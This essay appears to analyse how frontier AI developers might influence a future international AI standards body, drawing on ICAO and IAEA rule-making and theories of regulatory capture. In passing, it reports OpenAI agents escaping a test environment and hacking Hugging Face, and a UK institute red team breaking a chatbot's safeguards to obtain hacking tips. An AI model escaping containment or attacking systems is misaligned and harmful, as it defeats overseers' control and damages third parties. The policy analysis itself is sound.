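# How frontier AI developers could influence an international AI standards body: lessons from ICAO and the IAEA

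## How ICAO and the IAEA set safety rules, and what an AI equivalent might be

The world's common safety rules for civil aviation and nuclear power come from two intergovernmental organisations. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency in Montreal with 193 member states, sets standards for aircraft, crews, airports and air traffic control. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, publishes safety standards for reactors, radioactive waste, radiation sources and the transport of nuclear material. Only states make decisions in these organisations. Aircraft makers, airlines, reactor vendors and power companies have no vote, but their preferences still affect the rules through several regular influence channels. A trade association may hold an observer seat on a committee. A company may lend the secretariat an engineer or persuade its home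 government to argue its case. It may also be the only party with the data a rule depends on.

In September 2026 the leaders of some 20 countries asked UN members to explore a comparable institution for the most capable AI models. No such body exists yet, but if states created one, the companies that train those models would be in roughly the same position as Boeing or a reactor vendor today, except that AI companies hold more of the relevant expertise. That could make some of their channels of influence stronger than those in the older industries. How much stronger depends partly on procedure, because companies can try to be heard at every step where somebody drafts, comments or votes.

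### From panel to Council at ICAO

ICAO's rules are called Standards and Recommended Practices. It has over 12,000 of them, most in the 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded the organisation. ICAO says they usually take about two years to go from first proposal to adoption.

Suppose a state wants airliners over the ocean to report their position more often. States are one source of new work for ICAO, along with accident investigations, ICAO's own assemblies, regional bodies and industry, according to Uniting Aviation's *The making of a new ICAO Standard*. The Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body, then decides whether to take the item on. *Making SARPs*, by the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA), which takes part in the process, explains that the Commission normally accepts an item by approving a "job card"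 that describes the task.

An approved item goes to a panel, the expert group that writes the first full text. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that panels and working groups generally consist of specialists from both states and industry. Company engineers may therefore be present when the text is first drafted, well before any government has to take a position on it.

The panel's draft returns to the Commission. States nominate its nineteen members and ICAO's Council appoints them, but ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* describes them as independent experts who do not represent any state's interest. According to IFATCA's *ICAO Air Navigation Commission & Panels*, they meet for three nine-week sessions a year and review each draft twice. After the preliminary review, ICAO circulates the draft in a State Letter, and governments and international organisations reply. The final review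 takes those replies into account and ends in a recommendation to the 36-state Council. Under the Chicago Convention, an annex needs the votes of two-thirds of the Council, and it takes effect unless a majority of all member states register disapproval in time.

A state that dislikes the new reporting interval can still opt out of it. Article 38 of the Convention requires any state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard to notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. After an amendment, the state has sixty days to do so, and the Council then informs the other members. A standard is therefore binding only in the sense that a state must either follow it or openly declare where it does not. The duty is even weaker for recommended practices.

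Most of the pressure to comply with ICAO's standards comes from Article 33 of the Chicago Convention. Under it, states must recognise each other's airworthiness certificates and pilot licences only if the issuing state's requirements meet ICAO's minimum. A government that departs too far from the standards therefore risks its airlines' access to foreign airports.

### From profile to publication at the IAEA

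The IAEA's procedure is longer and better documented than ICAO's. An internal manual, *Step by Step Preparation and Review Process* (2020), divides it into 14 steps. One guide that has gone through these steps is DS513, which covers leadership, management and safety culture and merges two older guides.

Each standard starts as a document preparation profile, a proposal that justifies the new text and fixes its scope. A staff member called the technical officer writes the profile and sends it to the relevant safety standards committees. The five committees cover emergency preparedness, nuclear safety, radiation safety, transport and waste. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, sends its own inspectors to them and describes them as standing bodies of senior representatives, open to all IAEA member states. For DS513, the nuclear safety committee took the lead, and the other four reviewed the text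 along with a separate committee for nuclear security. The Commission on Safety Standards sits above the committees and must approve the profile before drafting can begin. It meets twice a year, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Global Safety Framework*.

The technical officer then proposes outside experts to help draft the text, including some put forward by committee members. Agency directors approve the names, and the group writes the text in "consultancy meetings". Governments have no formal vote at this stage.

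The IAEA's draft safety standard DS513 had its first committee review in May 2024. The agency's *Form for Comments* (2024) lists each comment in its own row and records whether it was accepted, modified or rejected, and why. One reviewer complained that quotations from a higher-ranking standard were hard to read, but the officer rejected the point because the agency had already settled how it quotes. The form is useful because outsiders can see who asked for a change and how the agency responded.

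The draft next goes to all member states, which normally have 120 days to comment. Comments must come through an official channel. The explanatory note to another draft, the IAEA's *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, lists these channels as the foreign ministry, the permanent mission to the IAEA or the national atomic energy authority. Under the manual, each government is expected to consult its national stakeholders first and submit a synthesis of their views, so a power company's view reaches the IAEA under its government's name. Observer organisations can also comment, but if an observer and a state contradict each other, the state's comment takes precedence.

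GRS's *Safety Standards in development* (2025), a list kept by a German nuclear safety organisation, shows that in March 2025 the officer was working through the states' comments on DS513. (Two other entries on the list are marked "withdrawn", so a proposal can also be dropped before publication.) By the end of May the guide was back with the committees. In the IAEA (2025) comment table from that round, a reviewer objected that a framework of safety-culture traits contained only descriptions and no recommendations. The officer changed "may" to "should" in the paragraph that introduces the framework and left the descriptions alone. In IAEA usage "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so changing one verb can alter what a regulator will later expect of an operator. A later IAEA status list has DS513 at step 14, publication.

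Guides such as DS513 appear under the authority of the Director General. The two higher ranks, Safety Fundamentals and Safety Requirements, also need approval from the 35-state Board of Governors. DS532 is a Safety Requirements document on the commissioning and operation of nuclear power plants, and states had until 5 December 2025 to comment on it. In an earlier round, recorded in another IAEA (2025) table, Pakistan asked to replace the word "components" with "items". It argued that "items" matched existing usage and cited, among other sources, guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation funded by power companies. The officer accepted the change. The change was trivial, and Pakistan also cited a guide from the US nuclear regulator, but an industry document had still helped to shape an international requirement without any company submitting a comment.

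The minimum times in the manual add up to between two and a half and three and a half years for a text that needs the Board's approval. The agency is aware that this is slow, and the IAEA's *Long term plan for the safety standards* calls for a review of the procedure and suggests using other publications, such as Safety Reports, for new technologies.

The delay would be more serious for AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face in July 2026. At its usual pace, ICAO would take until mid-2028 to adopt a rule proposed that month, and the IAEA would take until 2029 or 2030 to publish one. By then, developers would have replaced the models in question several times. An AI body would need a faster procedure, which would leave governments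 little time to build expertise they lack.

### What binds states, and what binds companies

The IAEA's Statute authorises the agency to set safety standards, but these bind only the agency in its own operations and states in projects that it assists. Otherwise, governments may write the standards into national law, adapt them or ignore them. Many regulators use them because they represent a consensus that would be hard to reproduce.

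The IAEA's better-known safeguards system is separate from its safety standards. Safeguards inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, under agreements that do bind those states. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have these inspectors in mind, but an AI body modelled on the safety standards would have much less power.

Neither organisation regulates companies directly. An aircraft maker answers to a national or regional aviation authority, and a reactor operator answers to its national nuclear regulator. These authorities decide what an international standard means in a particular case. A company can therefore influence a rule both while states are writing it and when its own regulator applies it.

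### What a frontier developer is

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and act as an autonomous agent. A company that only builds products using another company's model is not a frontier developer, however large it is.

The most capable AI models keep changing, so legislators have used a measurable proxy for capability, the amount of computation used in training. California's 2025 law on frontier AI covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25. As chips get cheaper, a threshold that once covered a few leading companies starts to cover many more, while better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less computation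 and stay below the threshold. Aircraft types and reactor designs change slowly enough for a regulator to define each one once and certify it, but an AI body would have to keep revising its definition of what it regulates, which would require current knowledge of the models.

### Three designs for an AI body

The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts earlier proposals into seven models, from scientific panels to joint research laboratories. A body that sets safety standards could fall under two of them, policy coordination and standards enforcement. Within these two models, the main choice is who decides, and three designs differ on this.

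The first is a treaty organisation like ICAO or the IAEA, with member states, a governing council and a secretariat. Most of the well-known proposals are for a body of this kind. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, with powers to inspect systems and require audits. Later that year Robert Trager and colleagues took ICAO as one of their models for an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a state's own regulation met an international standard, and other states would refuse imports that relied on AI from countries without a certificate. This resembles Article 33 of the Chicago Convention in that both use market access to enforce standards. Both proposals predate the present network of national AI institutes and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

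Public figures have continued to compare AI oversight with nuclear oversight. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested pairing an international research centre for advanced AI with an IAEA-like institute that would monitor unsafe projects. In September 2026, a candidate for UN Secretary-General also made the nuclear comparison, according to the headline of Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

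Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told Lenta.ru that an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Uranium is scarce and gives off radiation, whereas a trained model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. This objection is strong against a body that would track finished models, but weaker against one that would monitor training, which at the frontier still takes large data centres full of specialised chips. *International AI Institutions* adds a political objection, that analogies with organisations founded decades ago tend to overlook how far states have since moved towards extending existing bodies, and the United States towards non-binding agreements instead of treaties.

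The second design is a network of national AI institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the best known. Nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and Kenya, launched such a network with the European Union in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare test methods and have run joint exercises on the same models. The network has no treaty and issues no binding standards. Its influence is technical, since a test that several governments already use is a natural candidate for a later standard. It can also move faster than ICAO because nobody has to ratify anything. But countries without a capable institute have little say, and the institutes have relied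 heavily on developers' consent for access to unreleased models.

The third design is an industry-run authority, in which companies would write the standards and check one another's compliance, perhaps with governments observing. Biotechnology has a small precedent in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose member companies screen orders for dangerous DNA. *International AI Institutions* lists it among the more successful cases of soft law. In AI, the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is a step toward this design. So is an agreement, focused mainly on self-regulation, that technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Such an authority could draw directly on the people who know the models best. But the idea of influence channels would hardly apply to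 it, because the developers would already be making the decisions.

Real institutions mix these designs. ICAO is a treaty organisation, but its panels include industry experts. An AI body could similarly endorse standards that companies drafted and national institutes tried out. It would then be hard to tell from the body's formal design who shaped the standards.

### Where things stood in late 2026

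The United Nations General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). Neither sets standards. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives states a place to discuss it.

The strongest official request for something more is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September. Its signatories wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for the evaluators to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to explore a new international body that could write standards, make it possible to verify compliance, and call governments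 together once a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds. ICAO and the IAEA offer precedents for the first two tasks. The third has no close counterpart in either body's standard-setting, and someone would have to decide when a model had crossed a threshold. The signatories asked states only to explore such a body, which does not commit anyone to a treaty.

The Finnish copy listed leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and the statement was still open to more. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among them. The United States and China, home to most frontier developers, were not, and neither were Britain, France, Japan and India. ICAO also started without a great power, since the Soviet Union joined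 only in 1970, but it always had the United States, which built most of the world's airliners at the time. An AI body without the United States or China would write rules for companies that its members mostly do not regulate.

The United States and China stated their positions on 23 September, at the UN Security Council's first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation interpreted China's position as the opposite, and China has promoted its own World AI Cooperation Organization since July 2025. The two governments have still reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, so their disagreement about institutions does not rule out technical cooperation.

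Frontier developers also spoke at that meeting. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common international standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for evaluation and verification systems that states could use. Companies were thus helping to define the task of an AI standards body before one existed. But the agenda may not have been theirs alone, since Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, made a request close to Altman's, for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.

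In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety, which a French safety group dismissed as toothless (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to agree within a year on a multilateral framework with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua, 2026, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*). He proposed starting modestly, with agreement on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements (The Express Tribune, 2026, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*).

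Two days later, news of a vote showed how hard even this may be. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that a committee of the General Assembly had approved a resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. РАПСИ's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) reported that the text was a Russian draft supporting the existing panel and dialogue. It did not create a regulator. The European Union objected even though the European Commission's president had signed the September call for a new institution, so a government's support for the general idea is a poor guide to how it will vote on a particular text.

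## When industry influence becomes capture

A company can take part in every stage of an ICAO or IAEA standard without making it worse. The people who build aircraft and run reactors have knowledge the drafters need, and a standard written without them might be impractical or even unsafe. So we need to distinguish how AI developers could influence a standard from the harm they might do by influencing it.

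### Influence and capture

An influence channel is a regular route by which a company's preferences can affect how a rule is written or applied. The term is neutral, since a company can use the same committee seat to warn about a faulty part or to ask for an expensive inspection to be postponed. Showing that a company had influence is harder than showing that it had a channel. *Corporate Power and the Global Climate Regime*, a master's thesis (Youriev 2020), borrows a definition on which one actor influences another by intentionally communicating with it and so changing what it would otherwise have done. This definition is hard to apply, mainly because nobody can observe what a committee would have written if a company had stayed away.

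An institution is captured when its decisions mainly reflect the interests of a narrow group instead of those of the public. The OECD's *Preventing Policy Capture* (2017) similarly defines capture as public decisions being "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest towards a specific interest". Under this definition, a company that wins one argument has not captured the institution.

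The best-known academic theory of capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it mainly benefits them, for instance by keeping out new competitors. Stigler thought scholars could infer a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. Another economist, Roger Noll, replied that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners will almost always find some. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, recount this dispute and ask for stronger evidence. They speak of capture only if regulation repeatedly moves away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore say what the public interest is, in terms others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and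 show that the industry deliberately caused an appreciable part of the shift.

One famous case of alleged capture fails this test. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and later writers blamed the existing stations, which had an interest in keeping out rivals. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same volume, report that a closer look at the history found no evidence of improper pressure from the stations. Listeners and manufacturers had also wanted the decision.

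Requiring intent is probably too strict for a technical standards body, though. Moss and Carpenter themselves discuss "cultural capture", James Kwak's term for regulators adopting an industry's worldview while sincerely believing that they are serving the public. A committee of former AI company staff could write lax standards in good faith, and those standards would protect the public no better than deliberately lax ones.

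Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter call it weak if industry influence reduces a rule's net benefits but leaves the rule worth having, and strong if the rule is no longer worth having. A standard that developers have diluted can therefore still be better than none.

All of this requires some measure of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested using statutes passed by a legislature and upheld by the courts. The nearest equivalent for an international body is its founding treaty and the mandates its members have added since, but these can conflict. ICAO, as Youriev points out, is supposed both to promote the growth of aviation and to limit its emissions. An AI body would face a further difficulty because developers are already helping to define its task. If they also help to write its mandate, a standard that follows the mandate could favour them without counting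 as capture.

### An engineer corrects a mistake

Companies can attend meetings without influencing a standard, since drafters may not listen to them, or may listen and leave the text unchanged. When companies do influence the text, the change may benefit the public, so people are wrong to treat attendance as proof of influence, or influence as proof of capture, as they often do.

Presence, influence and harm each require different evidence. An attendance list is enough to prove presence. A comment table like the IAEA's proves that an officer considered a comment. It nearly proves that the comment changed the text, though someone else may have asked for the same change. Proving harm requires a judgment about what the rule should have been. For this reason, *Corporate Influence in Competition Policymaking* (Kaur and May, 2025), a background note for an OECD committee, suggests focusing on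 process. Officials can check whether a company disclosed its funding or supplied misleading data, but they can rarely show which policy would have emerged without the company's influence.

A developer can save money by influencing a standard through a proper process, without capturing the body that writes it. Suppose an AI standards body drafts a test of hacking ability, and developers must put expensive security around any model that solves more than half of the tasks. An engineer from one developer tells the drafters that the answers to some tasks are in a folder that the model can open. The body removes the folder, and every model's score falls. The model from the engineer's company drops from 55% to 40%, so the company no longer has to add the security and saves $30 million. This is not capture, because the old test was wrong and the public gains from an accurate one.

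Tai (2019), in *Harnessing Industry Influence*, argues that insulating regulators from industry deprives them of useful information, which companies pay to produce because they hope to gain from influencing policy. Reiss (2014) objects to the word "capture" because it implies that a close relationship between industry and regulator is bad before anyone has looked at the benefits. Both arguments have merit here, since an engineer whose employer had nothing at stake might never have read the test's code.

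But suppose the engineer has also noticed that the test gives the model only ten minutes per task, and that with two hours it would solve most of them, but doesn't tell the body. Everything the company told the body was true, and the body was right to accept the correction. Yet if company staff behave this way on every draft, the body will fix mistakes that cost developers money and miss those that save them money. The standards will then repeatedly shift in the industry's favour, as the OECD definition requires. Carpenter and Moss ask for evidence of action, which is hard to supply when staff have only stayed silent. A comment table would not help either, because it records only the comments people submit.

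Someone else would have discovered the time limit only if they understood the test well enough to question it. So whether the engineer's help is harmless depends more on who else could have done the same work than on the engineer's honesty.

### What researchers have measured

Most research on corporate influence over AI policy covers what companies do and say, but not what effect this has. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in January and February 2024. They showed interviewees a table of influence mechanisms and asked which were most relevant to AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence through academics in 10, and the selective release or withholding of information in nine. Interviewees' examples of agenda-setting included companies' efforts to make their own safety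 practices the default for regulation and to choose the metrics by which others judge harm. One interviewee compared debating technical details with these companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics.

Most of the experts feared rules that were too weak, or no rules at all. Only three discussed using AI policy to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern. One mentioned deliberate delay in AI standards-setting bodies.

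These figures show what experts had noticed, which may differ from what influenced policy. The sample was mostly American and partly a convenience sample, and the team did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. None suggested that companies were trying to shape the regulatory institutions themselves, though that answer might well be different now that developers are addressing the Security Council.

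*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) develops a taxonomy of 27 mechanisms in five categories, ranging from lobbying to disregard for existing laws, and applies it to 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports published around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. The paper counts 249 instances of these mechanisms, most often attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting around the law. The most frequent justification, found in 16% of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

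The totals depend heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of the Reuters sample. The totals also depend on the labellers' judgement. Two people labelled each article separately, choosing exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and none in common for 35, and then settled their differences by discussion. The taxonomy is also broad, counting corporate sponsorship of events as a mechanism of capture. Birhane and colleagues make no claim about effects on regulation, so the 249 instances are better understood as reported conduct that might lead to capture than as cases of captured rules.

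Youriev came closer to measuring changes in a text. The study compared the climate policies industry had asked for with those adopted by ICAO and by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. Company and trade association staff made up 36% of delegates at ICAO's environmental meetings and 38% at the IMO's, yet Youriev rated industry's influence on the outcome as high at ICAO and only medium at the IMO. If those ratings are right, counting delegates is a poor way to measure influence.

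The strongest evidence concerns CORSIA, ICAO's scheme under which airlines pay to offset growth in their emissions above a baseline. The baseline was to be average emissions across 2019 and 2020. Because the pandemic sharply reduced flights in 2020, that average would have been very low, and airlines would have had to offset much more. In March 2020 the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, proposed using 2019 alone. The United States and the EU came to support this, and ICAO's Council agreed in July. The change saved airlines an estimated $15 billion. ICAO justified the decision with IATA's own phrase, "inappropriate economic burden".

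This episode is good evidence of influence but weaker evidence of capture. It meets two of Carpenter and Moss's conditions fairly well, since IATA acted deliberately and the rule changed the way it wanted. It is less clear that the change went against the public interest. One can argue that a year when aircraft were grounded made no sense as a baseline, but one can also argue that a climate scheme should not have excused airlines from offsetting between 50 and 200 million tonnes of emissions. Governments that were already worried about their airlines might also have made the change without IATA's prompting.

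Youriev attributed the difference between the agencies mainly to economic structure. Airbus, Boeing and the big airlines are close to powerful governments, and the aviation industry takes a common position on climate. Shipping is more fragmented. Greece, whose shipowners run older fleets, supported speed limits, while Denmark, home to the container line Maersk, opposed them. Environmental groups had more success at the IMO, where more of the documents are public.

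The contrast may be less sharp than the ratings suggest. Youriev concludes that no major compromise in the IMO's strategy can be directly attributed to industry, but also quotes a delegate who said that the strategy's 2008 baseline, which shipping companies had lobbied for, was "given to industry". The thesis rests on eight interviews, mostly with delegates from non-governmental organisations, and on thin records from ICAO. It covers only climate rules, as of 2020. Industry influence over safety standards may look quite different, because airlines have their own reasons to want fewer crashes but gain little from stricter emissions rules.

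### Four questions about a channel

These studies, and the engineer's case, suggest four questions to ask about any influence channel:

- Who grants entry? A body can withdraw an observer seat that it gave out, but it cannot choose the delegates whom a government sends.
- Is there a substitute? The body may be able to get the same information or labour from a national AI institute, a university or a rival company.
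- Who can see it? Outsiders can check a published comment, but they have no way to check a conversation between a company and its home government.
- Who opposes it? Competitors, campaign groups and other states may have both the motive and the knowledge to object.

Kaur and May list similar signs of healthy engagement, including transparency, varied sources of knowledge and equal access for different stakeholders. In the hacking test, the body controlled entry and the correction was public. But nobody except the engineer knew about the ten-minute limit, so the body had no other source for that information and no opponent could raise the matter. A channel can look safe on some of these questions and still do damage because of the others.

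### When expertise makes a channel stronger

The claim that AI developers would have more influence than aircraft makers or reactor vendors rests on the developers' near-monopoly on expertise. But that expertise strengthens a channel of influence only if the channel provides something the standards body cannot get elsewhere.

Technical knowledge adds little when a company warns its government about lost jobs, so the warning works for an AI developer much as it would for a car maker. An engineer on loan to the secretariat is in a much stronger position if no one else there can design a test, at least until the body can hire another person with that skill. Developers' influence through the same channel can also change over time. If national AI institutes learned to run a test that only developers could run before, developers would lose some of their influence over that test even if they kept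 all their seats.

*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* models the extreme case, in which knowledge of what different policies would do is concentrated in the firm and the agency can learn only by monitoring it. Moss and Carpenter conclude from this line of work that decisions in such a field may seem to favour industry even when regulators are doing their best for the public, because regulators need the industry's information. They add that the result may still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Dependence on AI developers for information would therefore make capture easier, but it would not prove that capture had happened.

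The comparison with aviation and nuclear power could fail if those industries already dominate expertise as much as AI developers do. Airbus and Boeing account for 99% of large jet orders, and one ICAO delegate told Youriev that industry had been so dominant at ICAO because it traditionally held all the data. In that case, AI developers' near-monopoly on expertise would give them roughly the same influence that aircraft makers have today.

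Expertise might also matter less than political weight. Youriev attributes the industry's influence at ICAO mostly to its ties with powerful states. If such ties explain most corporate influence, the best predictor of developers' influence over an AI body would be how much the United States and China depend on their leading developers, and training a few hundred independent experts would change little.

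A third difficulty is that AI developers and aircraft makers may want different things. An aircraft maker loses orders when its planes crash, but an AI developer may not bear the losses when somebody misuses its model. The same channel of influence could therefore produce worse rules for AI even if developers had no more sway through it than aircraft makers do, and an observer could easily mistake the difference in motives for a difference in influence.

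Finally, the expertise may be less concentrated than people assume. Outside researchers and government testers can study a model without knowing how to build one, and that might be enough for many standards.

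## What frontier developers know that governments and outsiders do not

Frontier developers' "near-monopoly on frontier expertise" includes at least five advantages: practical skill in training large models, computing power for experiments, access to unreleased models, knowledge of what is coming next, and money to hire staff. Some of these gaps would be much easier to close than others. For example, a standards body can ask its members for more money, but if it has no right to see a model, it depends on the developer agreeing to show it.

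### Skill in training large models

Companies make nearly all leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which industry alone made 87 (91.6%) and universities alone made one. The list depends on its curators' judgement and includes many models well short of the frontier. No university or government has released a model that competes with the best.

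Much of what companies learn from training is practical, such as which mixtures of data work, how to rescue a training run that starts to fail, and which promising ideas fail at large scale. Outsiders used to learn some of this from published code. Stanford HAI reports that in 2020 about as many notable models came with open-source training code as without any, but that in 2025 developers withheld the code for 80 of 95 notable models and made it fully open source for only four. For several of their largest models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the model's size, how much data they used or how long training took.

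Many standards may not depend on this skill. Someone who tests whether a model can help a hacker mainly has to understand hacking and know how to get the most out of a model. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a team at the UK AI Security Institute broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and got it to give hacking tips. OpenAI had far more staff and knew far more about the model, but outsiders still found a weakness in its safeguards.

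Skill in training models matters more for standards about training itself. If a rule required developers to remove certain biology papers from their training data, only people who had tried this could say what the drawbacks would be and whether the model would infer the missing facts anyway.

Some of those people work outside the frontier companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, trained a model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B that performs comparably to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks, although Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The British and American institutes also employ former company staff, who bring their skill with them. But this kind of skill goes out of date, and a researcher who left a developer in 2023 has no experience of training a 2026 model.

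### Computing power

Government and university laboratories ran many of the early leading AI supercomputers. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Public capacity still grew 1.8-fold a year, but private capacity grew 2.7-fold.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares developers' computing power using the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, as the unit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Roughly half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest ran its products. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026.

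Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, but a good test can still be expensive. In July 2026 the UK institute warned that cheap tests may understate what a model can do in cyberattacks, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026)). The hypothetical hacking test with a ten-minute limit per task could understate a model's abilities in the same way. A public tester may only be able to pay for ten minutes, even if the developer can afford to find out what its model does in two hours.

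Governments could buy more computing power, though, because developers don't control most of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI uses 10% to 15% of the world's working AI capacity, and that the five best-equipped developers together probably use less than half. Large cloud companies own most of the chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. A standards body could rent some too, although the owner might be Google, which trains frontier models itself.

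Renting may become harder. In May, Epoch AI reported that the hourly price of renting these chips had risen by about 30% this year. It also worked through a simple case in which Anthropic and OpenAI start with a fifth of the world's capacity, expand a third faster than everyone else, and have about 80% in five years. Epoch AI calls this illustration naive, since nobody knows whether such growth can last, but it suggests that public bodies shouldn't assume chips will always be available at today's price.

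### Unreleased models and plans for the next ones

A frontier developer usually has a model that nobody outside the company has used. Its staff can measure what the model does months before any customer can, and in most countries governments get early access only if the company agrees. The UK AI Security Institute has early access this way. CAISI, its American counterpart, also tests frontier models under voluntary agreements, but the companies have no legal duty to listen to it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The US agency that defends critical infrastructure still lacked access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after its release, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

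Outsiders may see very little of a model even after its release. Stanford HAI lists 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 as released through an API, which lets users send questions and read the answers while the model stays on the company's own servers. These users cannot examine the model itself, whereas an airline that buys an aircraft can take it apart.

Developers also know what they plan to train next and which lines of research have worked. IFP describes a large information gap between industry and government. Competition leads companies to keep much of what they know secret, and the few briefings policymakers receive tend to be general and "sanitized". When Anthropic released Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the first half of 2026, the White House hurriedly set up a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Experts had warned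 for more than a year that models would soon reach this level, and the government knew about the trend but was still unprepared.

Knowing how its next model performs would be very useful to a developer negotiating a standard. Suppose a committee is choosing the score on a biology test above which a developer must add costly safeguards. The best public models score about 60%. One company knows that its next model scores 74%, and it argues for a threshold of 75%, giving respectable technical reasons. Other delegates can assess those reasons, but they cannot know why the company prefers that number. An aircraft maker would find it harder to hide such a motive because, to win orders, it has to announce a new airliner years before delivery.

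This advantage is temporary, because other models catch up. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and study, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the gap at six to seven months. Both estimates cover only cyber ability and count from a closed model's release, so open models are further behind what developers have in-house. Still, a university can probably study the inner workings of a model about as capable as one that was secret a year or so earlier.

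If an AI standards body worked at ICAO's usual pace, much of what only developers knew when drafting began would be public before anyone voted. But an AI body would have to work faster, so it would make decisions while developers still knew much more than everyone else. It would therefore depend on them more, unless it had its own access to their models.

Outsiders can also estimate some of what companies keep secret. Analysts work out a developer's computing power from its electricity use, accounts and data centre size, but the results can be rough. Epoch AI's estimate for Google DeepMind ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100s.

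### What public testers can spend

The two best-known national AI institutes are tiny next to the companies they test:

| Organisation | Money | People |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $50 billion in 2026 on computing power alone | thousands of employees |
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, plus an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | over 100 technical staff |
| US CAISI | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million in 2026 from a loan | less than a third of the UK institute's staff |

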